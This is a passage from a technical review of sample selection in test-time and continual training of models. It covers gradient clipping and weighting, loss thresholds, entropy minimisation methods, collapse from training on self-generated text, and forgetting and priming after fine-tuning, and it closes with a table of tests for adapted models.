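Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c to length c, so a plain gradient descent step is at most ηc long. In the quadratic example with a weight of 5 and c = 1, the parameter no longer diverges, but it keeps bouncing within 0.03 of the minimum. Clipping also erases differences between weights. A gradient of length 8 with a weight of 0.25 still has length 2, so clipping it to 1 gives the same step as full weight would. For this reason, *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) applies its multiplier after clipping when varying the strength of updates. If the program clips the summed gradient of a batch, one extreme sample also shrinks the contributions of all the others.

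Normalising divides the weights by their average, so the typical step stays the same size whether losses are high or low. The model then learns no faster from a batch full of new material than from a familiar one. One sample in a batch of 64 can still have a weight of almost 64. If samples are processed one at a time, every normalised weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect. Dividing by a running average over earlier samples avoids this, but the average lags behind when the stream changes.

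Capping sets an upper limit on each weight, so it no longer distinguishes hard samples from extremely hard ones. This loses little, because gradient length barely grows at very high losses and many of the extreme samples are noise. In prioritised experience replay, Schaul and colleagues divided all weights by the largest, so that weights could only reduce the size of an update. They also cut the learning rate by a factor of four, because high-error samples produce larger gradients.

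Pure selection mostly avoids this problem because no weight exceeds 1, but the samples it keeps have larger gradients, which can still require a lower learning rate.

### Fixed and percentile thresholds

Suppose the losses of the prompts in a stream follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, and learning lowers their average from 4 to 2. One program selects every prompt with a loss above 3, and another selects the 30 percent with the highest losses.

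| Average loss | Share selected by a fixed threshold of 3 | Threshold that selects the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.3 |

The fixed threshold selects fewer prompts as the model improves, which Hu and colleagues believe happened to TLM online. This is useful when the remaining loss is irreducible, because training then mostly stops by itself. But training also stops when there is more to learn, since the model isn't trained on a prompt once its loss falls below 3. Late in the stream, the prompts still above the threshold are increasingly those whose loss won't fall at all.

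With a percentile threshold, the program keeps training on the same share of samples even when only irreducible loss remains. This makes a good model worse, as in the earlier example where all the selected images were mislabelled. The model's average loss rises, but a rule based only on ranks cannot detect this. A fixed threshold causes the same problem if individual noisy samples exceed it, as mislabelled samples usually do. A fixed threshold works better for long texts, because unpredictable words average out and the irreducible loss of most texts can lie below the threshold.

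A change of subject also affects the two rules differently. If every prompt on the new subject has a loss above 3, the fixed threshold selects all of them until the model has adapted. This produces a run of large updates and can exceed the available compute. If all the new losses are higher than all the old ones, Selective-Backprop with β = 2 selects about 61 percent of the samples while the list of recent losses refills, then returns to its usual third. If the stream instead moves to an easier subject, the share falls to about 11 percent while the list refills.

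A program can combine the rules by selecting the highest-ranked samples only if their loss also exceeds a fixed minimum. The percentile then limits the compute, and training can stop when no sample exceeds the minimum. Choosing the minimum still requires a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

### When the model supplies the target

So far the targets have come from outside the model. When a stream of images has no labels, a common alternative is to make the model more certain of its own predictions. Tent (2021) does this by taking gradient steps that lower the entropy of the predictions, changing only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.

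For two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first class. The entropy H changes with z as follows:

dH/dz = −p(1 − p) · z

Lowering the entropy therefore increases z if it is positive and decreases it if it is negative, so the step always favours the answer that is already more probable. This can help when noise or blur has made the model less certain but not wrong. But minimising entropy has a degenerate solution, because a model that gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty has zero entropy.

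Later methods select samples to reduce this risk. EATA (2022) skips samples whose entropy is above a threshold or whose predictions resemble recent ones, and gives the most weight to the most confident of the rest. SAR (2023) also drops high-entropy samples, because their gradients can be large and noisy. It looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the entropy, and resets the model when signs of collapse appear.

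DeYO (2024) addresses samples for which low entropy is misleading. A classifier may confidently predict "waterbird" only because there is water in the background. DeYO cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and recomputes the probability of the predicted class. If the probability hardly falls even though shuffling has destroyed the bird's shape, the prediction probably relied on colour or background, so DeYO skips the sample.

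This advice seems to contradict the case for training on hard examples. The table shows three images for a cat-versus-dog classifier. The threshold is 0.28, which is 40 percent of the maximum entropy, EATA's usual setting.

| Probability of "cat" | True answer | Loss against the true answer | Entropy | Selection by high loss | Selection by low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Cat | 0.01 | 0.06 | Skips it | Trains towards "cat" |
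| 0.55 | Dog | 0.80 | 0.69 | Trains towards "dog" | Skips it |
| 0.99 | Dog | 4.61 | 0.06 | Trains towards "dog" | Trains towards "cat" |

Training on high-loss samples makes sense when the target comes from outside the model, because a high loss then means the target contains something the model did not predict. TLM can favour high-perplexity prompts for this reason, since it trains on tokens a user wrote. When the target is the model's own prediction, it makes sense to drop uncertain samples instead, because the target itself may be wrong. The two rules are compatible as long as it is clear where the target comes from. Either can still fail, the first when labels are wrong and the second when the model makes confident mistakes, as in the last row.

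Even with self-generated targets, dropping uncertain predictions does not always help. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 5.6-billion-parameter model that takes speech and text as input, resetting it after every five recordings. One version trained only on tokens the model gave a probability of at least 0.8. In speech recognition with background noise, the share of wrong words fell from 5.83 to 4.99 percent after five steps with this filter. Without it, the share fell to 5.23 percent after three steps, then rose to 5.49 percent after five. But translation, question answering and speech recognition with echo all did best without a filter. Wu and colleagues suggest that under harder conditions too few tokens pass the threshold for the model to learn from.

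### Entropy minimisation in language models

Hu and colleagues adapted Tent and EATA to language models by lowering the entropy over 80 generated tokens. In their offline tests of four models on seven sets of domain questions and instructions, Tent scored below the unadapted model in 26 of 28 cases and EATA did so in 23. Many scores were close to zero. On one dataset, a Qwen model adapted with EATA scored exactly zero on every overlap measure, which suggests that it returned empty answers.

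Zheng and colleagues later found far less damage with the same number of tokens and the same entropy threshold. The table gives the average ROUGE score over the four specialist domains, with both papers testing online:

| Test | Unadapted model | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.172 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.168 |

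In the later test, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell only from 39.0 percent to 37.7 percent with Tent and to 38.0 percent with EATA. But Tent lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5 to 70.2 percent.

The difference between offline and online adaptation can't explain the gap, because both rows of the table are online. The models are closely related, but different versions may react differently to the same update. Hu and colleagues updated once every 100 inputs, while Zheng and colleagues give no such interval. Neither paper states a separate learning rate for Tent and EATA, though the learning rate may be the most important setting. For TLM, Hu and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times lower on reasoning tests than on domain questions. If Tent used the same rates, that would explain why it barely changed the GSM8K accuracy of three of their four models while its domain scores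 collapsed. These results show that entropy minimisation is fragile in language models, but not that it always ruins their accuracy.

In the online test by Hu and colleagues, EATA's filter skipped only 57 of 5,000 inputs, so it had little chance to help. One possible reason is the threshold, which both papers give as 0.4. In image classification, EATA multiplies 0.4 by the logarithm of the number of classes. For Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that would give 4.7, an entropy that few predictions exceed. Another possible reason is feedback. Minimising entropy makes the model more certain, so more inputs pass a fixed entropy threshold over time, including inputs it gets wrong, whereas fewer pass TLM's filter.

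The usual way of minimising entropy in text is also mathematically incomplete, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*. An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, so changing the parameters also changes which texts it generates. Let h(y) be the sum of the entropies at all positions of a generated text y. The gradient of the total entropy is

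∇H = E[h(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇h(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of the text and E is the average over texts that the model generates. Most earlier methods generate one text, treat it as fixed and lower the entropy at each position, which gives only the last term. The other term makes texts with high total entropy less likely. If one opening word leads to predictable sentences and another to uncertain ones, the usual method only sharpens whichever continuation it has generated, while the full gradient also shifts probability between the opening words.

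Huang and colleagues tested this on Whisper, a speech recognition model, which they reset after each recording. Averaged over ten kinds of noise, 22.5 percent of words were wrong without adaptation, 21.9 percent with the usual method and 20.8 percent with the full gradient. Using the 16 most probable transcriptions instead of random ones lowered the error to 19.2 percent. Part of that gain comes from better search, since searching for the most probable transcription without adaptation also reduced errors, and in Polish it reduced them more than adaptation did. The extra term needs several samples to be useful, because with only one, its estimate was so noisy that the full gradient did worse than the incomplete one.

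Because Whisper started each recording with its original weights, errors could not build up over a stream. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the full gradient would have prevented Tent's collapse in language models.

SyTTA, a 2025 method for language models, combines the perplexity of the input with the entropy of the output in its loss. The input's tokens come from the user, so a model can't reduce the perplexity term by generating the same word over and over. This gives SyTTA some protection that Tent lacks, but a model could in principle predict prompts well and still give degenerate answers.

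### Training on generated text

Luo and colleagues measured what happens when a model keeps learning from its own text. Their experiments concern the source of the training text, not the selection of high-loss samples. Most of the experiments used TTT-E2E, a design whose ordinary training already includes weight updates during reading. The models have 125 million, 760 million and 3 billion parameters and update part of their last layers after every chunk of 1,024 tokens.

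Each stream was 128K tokens long (K = 1,024). It began with 8K tokens from a book, and the model then generated 105 chunks. At intervals, Luo and colleagues computed the loss on later passages from the same book, then restored the model's state so the test didn't affect the stream. They compared a model that kept its updates on generated text with one that processed its own text in the same way but discarded those updates.

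Keeping the updates raised the loss on the book by 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 for the three models, from smallest to largest. For the smallest, the final loss was 6.39 instead of 3.38 (a perplexity of about 600 instead of 30). The two versions were still close after the first 16K tokens, so a short test would have missed the problem. By the end, the smallest model's output consisted almost entirely of repeated phrases.

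To isolate the effect of feedback, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model generate all the text while another copy learned from it. The learner still trained on generated text, but its updates could no longer change the text it trained on next. Freezing the generator removed 98.3 percent of the damage at 125 million parameters and 98.8 percent at 760 million. In a related comparison, the learner's weights moved farther from their starting point with the frozen generator than in the feedback loop, so the total size of the updates does not explain the damage.

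The learning rate still mattered. When Luo and colleagues updated an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Adam, training on self-generated text raised the loss by 1.23 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but by only 0.03 at 10⁻⁵, which is indistinguishable from zero. The lower rate kept most of the benefit of learning from real text, reducing the loss by 0.14, compared with 0.17 at the higher rate.

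Luo and colleagues measured the effect of a single update in the smallest model by copying the model just before a generated chunk, letting both copies process the chunk and keeping the update in only one. When the model had already been learning from its own text, keeping the update lowered the loss on the chunk by 0.035 on average but raised the loss on the next real passage by 0.038. That increase grew from 0.006 at the earliest position to 0.113 at the latest. With a frozen generator, the update lowered the loss on the chunk by 0.145 and raised the loss on the real passage by only 0.002. The loss on the real passage rose more when the gradients of the passage and the generated chunk pointed in opposing directions, which fits the earlier argument that a gradient's direction matters as well as its length.

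### Selecting from generated text

Selecting high-loss samples from text the model generated itself would be a problem because a high loss means only that the model happened to draw an improbable token. The text contains no outside information about which tokens should be more likely. If the model samples tokens from its own probabilities p, the average logit gradient is the sum of pₖ(p − eₖ) over all tokens k, which is zero.

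Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Training on every sampled token leaves these probabilities unchanged on average. Training only on tokens with a loss above 1 selects just the rare token, and each update makes it more likely until its probability reaches 0.37. A percentile rule would continue until both tokens were equally likely. High-loss selection therefore pushes the model towards random text.

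Common sampling settings have the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens during generation, which on average makes the model more certain of those that remain. When they allowed all tokens, the extra loss at the end of the stream fell from 3.01 to 1.45, but it was still rising. A high-loss selector might counteract the drift towards repetition for a while, but only by training on random draws. Once the text became repetitive, its loss would be low, so a fixed threshold would stop most updates, while a percentile threshold would keep selecting some of the repetitive text. Luo and colleagues did not test these predictions about selectors.

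A selector could also do harm in a stream that mixes real and generated text. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones at even intervals, 6 percent of the damage remained. When they grouped the same 33 real chunks into bursts, about 60 percent remained, because the model learned from up to 12 generated chunks in a row instead of 3. A selector that skips real text because the model already predicts it well can also leave the model learning from long runs of generated text.

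The simplest remedy is to record where each text came from and never train on the model's own output. If those records are unreliable, a program can test each update before keeping it. Luo and colleagues computed the loss on a separate real passage before and after each update and kept the update only if the loss did not rise. On streams of generated text, the test rejected more than 90 percent of the updates and prevented almost all of the damage. On a stream of real text, it kept 89 of 113 updates, and the model did slightly better than one that kept them all. Resetting the weights every eight chunks removed 94 percent of the damage but preserved only 44 percent of the benefit of learning from real text.

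## Forgetting and spillover into unrelated knowledge

A model uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so an update on a text about hurricanes can change how it does arithmetic. Forgetting means the model gets worse at something it could do before, and spillover means new material appears in answers where it doesn't belong. The case for training on high-loss samples depends on neither doing much harm.

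An update changes the loss on an old sample through the same first-order and second-order terms that determine whether it helps with later data. If the model has learned the old sample well, that sample's gradient is close to zero, so the first-order term almost vanishes. The second-order term usually raises the loss, by an amount that grows with the square of the step length. High-loss samples tend to produce long steps, which can therefore cause severe forgetting even when short steps appear harmless.

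### Masking the tokens a model predicts worst

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse of high-loss selection. The method runs the original model once over the fine-tuning data and removes every token with a perplexity above a threshold from the loss. The removed tokens stay in the text as context. A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so a threshold of 2.5 removes tokens to which the model gave a probability below 40 percent. These made up 20 to 24 percent of all tokens.

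The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested it on MBPP and four other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | Original model | Trained on all tokens | Trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (the target task) | 59.3 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 31.4 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.6 | 18.5 | 75.4 |
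| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 78.2 | 59.1 | 78.9 |
| BIRD, database queries | 20.5 | 17.6 | 20.7 |

Training on all tokens lowered accuracy on the other four tasks by an average of 34.71 percent relative to the original model. With masking, there was little or no forgetting. The paper's headline figure is a fall of 0.16 percent, but the accuracies in its table work out to a gain of 1.9 percent.

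Some of the measured loss may come from a change in answer format rather than forgetting. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accounts for more than half of the average loss, and its grading program extracts the answer from a prescribed format. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on solutions to competition mathematics, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 31.7 percent to zero. The model probably stopped writing its answers in a form the program could read, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have removed all its ability to do arithmetic.

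Wu and colleagues propose that training on predictable tokens causes less forgetting because it needs only small weight changes. The change in Llama's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, was 17.75 after training on all tokens and 0.55 with masking. But the direction of the change evidently matters as well as its size. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the reference solutions, its weights changed by 5.69 and it lost 38 percent on the other tasks. When it trained on its own rewording of those solutions, its weights changed by 5.78 but it lost only 3 percent. Strong regularisation held Llama's change to 0.54 without masking, and the model still lost 11 percent.

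The results of the control runs differed by model. For Llama, masking a random quarter of the tokens or the easiest quarter left the average loss between 33 and 40 percent, so the choice of tokens mattered. For Gemma, both controls reduced the loss from 38 to about 8 percent, which suggests that much of the damage in the ordinary run came from something other than the hardest tokens.

A lower learning rate also prevented most of the forgetting. When the researchers cut it from 2·10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, Llama lost only 1.6 percent on the other tasks, even when the loss included every token. Masking prevented most of the forgetting at the normal learning rate.

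It is less clear how much the masked model learned, because its improvement on MBPP could be mostly chance. It answered seven more of the 378 problems correctly, but a version with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions gained five even though its reported weight change was zero.

Masking also removes the tokens that carry new information. In the earlier example, "The patient took quinine", a model with a threshold of 2.5 would train only on "The" and "took". Masking can work when the data demonstrate a skill the model mostly has, but it can't teach a new name, price or date.

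### Priming

Learning a single surprising text can change answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,320 short texts, which range from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contains one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a place, a job or a food. In a separate run for each text, the text took one of the eight places in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. The researchers then measured how probable the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme:

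S_prime = average over openings X of P_after(keyword | X) / P_before(keyword | X)

One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model also named vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, an effect the researchers call priming. Priming was much weaker when the prompt was about another theme, such as countries or jobs.

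Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when the model's output hasn't visibly changed. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100. But when Sun and colleagues had the model generate text, the keyword appeared more often.

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in the text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 10⁻³ (a loss of 6.9) and very little when it was above. The pattern held within each group of 110 texts that share a keyword. All texts in such a group have the same denominators in their score, so the pattern can't arise just because rare words have more room to become probable. It also held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it.

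Keyword probability correlated with priming more consistently than the loss on the whole text did. A single word has little effect on a text's average loss. In a 60-token text, lowering the keyword's probability from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ adds 9.2 to the total loss but raises the text's perplexity by only 17 percent. Such a word would barely affect a program that selects whole texts by perplexity, but a program that selects single tokens by high loss would pick it first.

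The cause is unknown. Plausibly, memorising an improbable word takes a larger change to the model, which then spills over. In PaLM 2, priming rose in step with memorisation over the first five updates, but in Llama and Gemma it did not.

One of the two remedies Sun and colleagues found is to rewrite the text to make the keyword less surprising. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion is changed to call them bright red-orange first, and then give vermilion as the more exact word. This spreads the surprise over several words. Such rewriting reduced priming by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models, and PaLM 2 still memorised the original text. Plain rewording helped less. In a stream, each rewrite would require another model to generate text, which can take more compute than the update itself.

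The other remedy undoes the largest 8 percent of parameter changes after 20 updates and keeps the rest. This cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 percent and left memorisation largely intact. Undoing only the top 4 percent had a mild effect. Keeping only the top 15 percent preserved both memorisation and priming.

The researchers have no explanation for this, but a small example shows how it could work. Suppose training raises the logit of "vermilion" by 9 in the training text. One weight that acts in every colour sentence contributes 3, and 20 other weights contribute 0.3 each. A sentence about sand uses the shared weight and only two of the others, so the logit there rises by 3.6 and the word becomes about 37 times as probable. Undoing the change to the shared weight reduces this to 1.8 times, while the training text keeps two thirds of its logit increase.

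### What "unknown" means

Priming concerns improbable words in mostly invented texts. Real facts that a model doesn't know cause a related problem. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied it in a PaLM 2 model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. Each time, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours probable answers. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was always correct, "maybe known" if it was correct only some of the time, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever correct, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was correct.

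None of these categories is the same as a high loss. Suppose that answers are single tokens and that the probabilities are the same for all ten prompts:

| Probability of the correct answer | Competing answers | Loss | Correct answers expected in 160 samples | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 990 answers at 0.001 each | 4.61 | 15 | Highly known |
| 0.2 | One answer at 0.8 | 1.61 | 9 | Weakly known |
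| 0.01 | One answer at 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.02 | Unknown |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss, but the model always ranks the correct answer first in one and almost never gives it in the other. A known fact can also have a high loss because its wording is unfamiliar. For example, a model that would answer "in northern France" may give "France" a low probability. Computing the loss takes one forward pass, whereas this test of knowledge takes 170 generated answers.

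Fine-tuning on unknown facts was slow, and at first it did little harm. The researchers mixed known and unknown questions and stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned everything, and it was worse at other questions. The table gives test accuracy in percent after training on facts from one category only:

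| Training facts | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

A model trained to convergence on unknown facts got wrong nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Its accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" kept accuracy from falling late in training on the questions the model still answered.

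A single pass over a stream reassuringly resembles stopping early in the experiment. But using the saved compute for extra steps on the hardest samples brings training closer to the late stage of the experiment, when the model has memorised what it did not know.

### How new facts damage old ones

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to control which facts a model had learned. Each person has a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about majors, for example, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on majors it had already learned fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other attributes and on real facts also fell, but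 by less.

Accuracy declined slowly at first as the share of unfamiliar examples of one attribute grew, as long as a few familiar ones remained. When the researchers removed the familiar examples of that attribute, even a small number of unfamiliar ones severely reduced accuracy. Selection by loss could also remove the familiar examples, because it skips samples that the model already predicts well.

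Training on unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy more on tasks with similar wording than on tasks with the same meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 percent on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Researchers disagree about which part of the model causes these errors. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after learning unfamiliar facts, and that a penalty on changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models of about 44 million parameters on similar biographies and found that attention barely changed. They reproduced the forgetting in a network with no attention at all, which points to the feed-forward layers, where new associations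 overwrite old ones. The penalty experiment doesn't settle the question, because each attention layer's output depends on the feed-forward layers below it, so the penalty also restrains those.

The timing of forgetting also differs. In the small models, accuracy on previously learned people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. PaLM 2 still answered 95.6 percent of highly known questions correctly at its peak, even when it trained only on unknown facts. Model size, learning rate and the lack of familiar data could all contribute to this difference. An early collapse is worse for online adaptation because the model has to keep answering questions while it learns.

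### The cost of avoiding hard samples

New knowledge is by definition something the model predicts poorly, so a rule that avoids high losses also avoids most of what the model could learn from a stream. For example, a perplexity mask would remove many of the names and numbers that CaMeLS weighted most heavily. The penalty in CaMeLS's training objective is another way to limit spillover, without avoiding such tokens.

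There is less direct evidence that emphasising hard samples helps a model keep learning. When Pache and van Rossum added new classes to an image classifier, updating mainly on mistakes saved compute but did not improve learning.

Facts of intermediate difficulty may offer a compromise. In the experiment on PaLM 2, training on "maybe known" facts gave the best accuracy, ahead of the facts the model knew best. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Gradual Learning* with a two-stage method. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on "maybe known" facts. When they tested it again, 31 percent of the "weakly known" facts had moved up at least one category, although the model had never trained on them. Only 3 percent of the unknown facts had become "maybe known" or better. The second stage added the facts that had become "maybe known" to the training data. Some facts changed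 category by chance, because the categories depend on sampled answers, but a repeat test of the untrained model indicated that training caused a large share of the changes.

The method increased the amount of knowledge acquired in fine-tuning by 24 percent. This suggests learning the moderately hard samples first and returning to the hardest ones once they have become easier. A program could do this in a stream by storing the hardest samples for later, but that would delay learning the information that is newest to the model. A fact unconnected to anything the model knows may never become easier to learn.

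### Low-rank updates and replay

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common safeguard against forgetting, but its low rank does not guarantee that unrelated knowledge is unaffected. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-8 adapter responds to only eight input directions, which would contain about 0.2 percent of a random input's squared length. Real inputs can overlap with those directions much more, because texts on many subjects share the same strong directions. The rank also does not limit the size of the change.

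Hu and colleagues use LoRA in TLM to preserve the model's original knowledge, and in their check on GSM8K it did so better than updating all the weights. GSM8K tests only mathematics, so this doesn't show what happened to other abilities. In the fine-tuning experiments by Wu and colleagues, the Gemma model lost 38 percent on other tasks with LoRA and 32 percent with full updates, so LoRA's low rank gave no protection. DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, lost only 9 percent. With masking, the loss was close to zero in all three cases.

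Training with LoRA also causes forgetting when the training facts are partly familiar to the model. In the first stage of Gradual Learning, which used LoRA, about 21 percent of the Qwen2 model's "highly known" facts dropped to a lower category, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the figure was 14 percent. However, removing the LoRA adapter restores the old model exactly.

Replay mixes familiar samples into training so that their gradients counteract harmful changes. In each epoch of their second stage, Li and colleagues added "highly known" facts equal to a fifth of that pool. In the small models Zucchet and colleagues studied, replay helped restore old knowledge by the end of training but did not prevent the initial collapse.

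With the same data, Dang and colleagues got better results by placing the familiar samples at the end of training than by mixing them in. When familiar samples made up 20 percent of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on familiar facts, and even 5 percent helped considerably. The benefit extended to kinds of fact that the familiar samples didn't cover, so they did more than remind the model of particular answers. A stream has no end, so a program could instead add a short run of familiar samples after each burst of new ones.

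A program can also choose the old samples that an update would hurt most. Maximally interfered retrieval, a method for classifiers that learn from a stream, keeps a store of old samples and tries out the next update before making it. If g is the gradient of the new sample, the score of a stored sample j is the rise in its loss:

sⱼ = ℓⱼ(θ − ηg) − ℓⱼ(θ)

The program then trains on the new sample and the stored samples with the highest scores. For a small step, sⱼ is about −η (g · gⱼ), so these are the samples whose gradients most oppose g. Like reducible loss, the score subtracts a baseline, so a mislabeled stored sample whose loss stays high gets a score near zero, whereas ranking by loss would put it first.

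Scoring 50 stored samples takes 100 forward passes, two for each, in addition to the trial update. Training on ten random samples takes the equivalent of 30. Targeted selection has to work much better than random selection to justify the extra computation, and the replay experiments on language models described here did not test whether it does.

Familiar samples in a stream act as a form of replay, and selection by loss reduces this replay by skipping them. Their gradients are small while the model predicts them well, but grow as soon as an update damages the knowledge needed to predict them. A program that computes the loss on every sample will then train on such a sample when one arrives. This protects only knowledge of subjects that keep appearing in the stream. If the stream contains no more arithmetic, the model can lose its ability to do arithmetic without any high losses showing the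 damage.

### Testing what an adapted model has learned

A falling loss on the stream is a poor measure of such damage, and even of whether the model can use what it has learned. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented access codes, such as "lixume-235" for an archive called "novari". After one LoRA update on a sentence containing the code, they removed the sentence and asked the model for the code.

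The loss on the sentence fell by about 1.0 to 1.2, and the loss on the correct answer fell by 0.5 to 0.7. But none of the three models produced a correct code in 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. In one typical case, the loss on the answer fell from 5.29 to 4.70. The answer became more likely, but its probability was still below 1 percent, and the model kept replying "1234567890".

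More updates produced recall, at a price. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Updates per fact | Correct, direct question | Correct, reworded question | Correct on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

By the time the model could recall most codes, it failed on nine out of ten unrelated prompts. Song and colleagues used a high learning rate (5·10⁻⁴) and did not test any number of updates between 4 and 16 at this rank, so gentler training might strike a better balance between recall and unrelated knowledge. They also did not use replay. The experiment does show that the most damaged model would have ranked best if only recall had been tested.

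The updated models also handled conflicting facts poorly. In all 72 cases where a later text corrected a code, they gave neither the old code nor the new one. When a separate memory replaced the outdated sentence and put the new one into the prompt, the answer contained only the correct code in 68 cases. External memory can also fail. In a harder test, a simple keyword search ranked the outdated sentence above the correction every time.

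The results also depend on whether the model returns to its original weights between tests. On ordinary passages, one update lowered the loss on the next chunk of text by 0.063. When updates accumulated over the stream, the loss fell by 0.384, so most of that gain came from earlier text. The accumulated gain is useful for adapting to a stream, but it isn't evidence that the model can learn a fact from one exposure.

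These results suggest what to test when comparing ways to select samples. Suppose a stream contains the sentence "The Riverside clinic now closes at 4 pm".

| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | How late can I visit the Riverside clinic? | The model has memorised a sentence but can't use the fact |
| Related subject | When does the Riverside library close? | The new closing time spills over into other answers |
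| Unrelated task | A school mathematics problem | The model has forgotten an older ability |
| Conflict | A later text changes the time to 5 pm | The model repeats the old time or gives both |
| Reset | The same update from the original weights | Earlier updates produced the apparent gain |

The related prompts should share a theme and some wording with the new text, because priming was strongest within a theme and errors spread most between similarly worded questions. A mathematics test alone would not reveal that a model now says every building in town closes at 4 pm.
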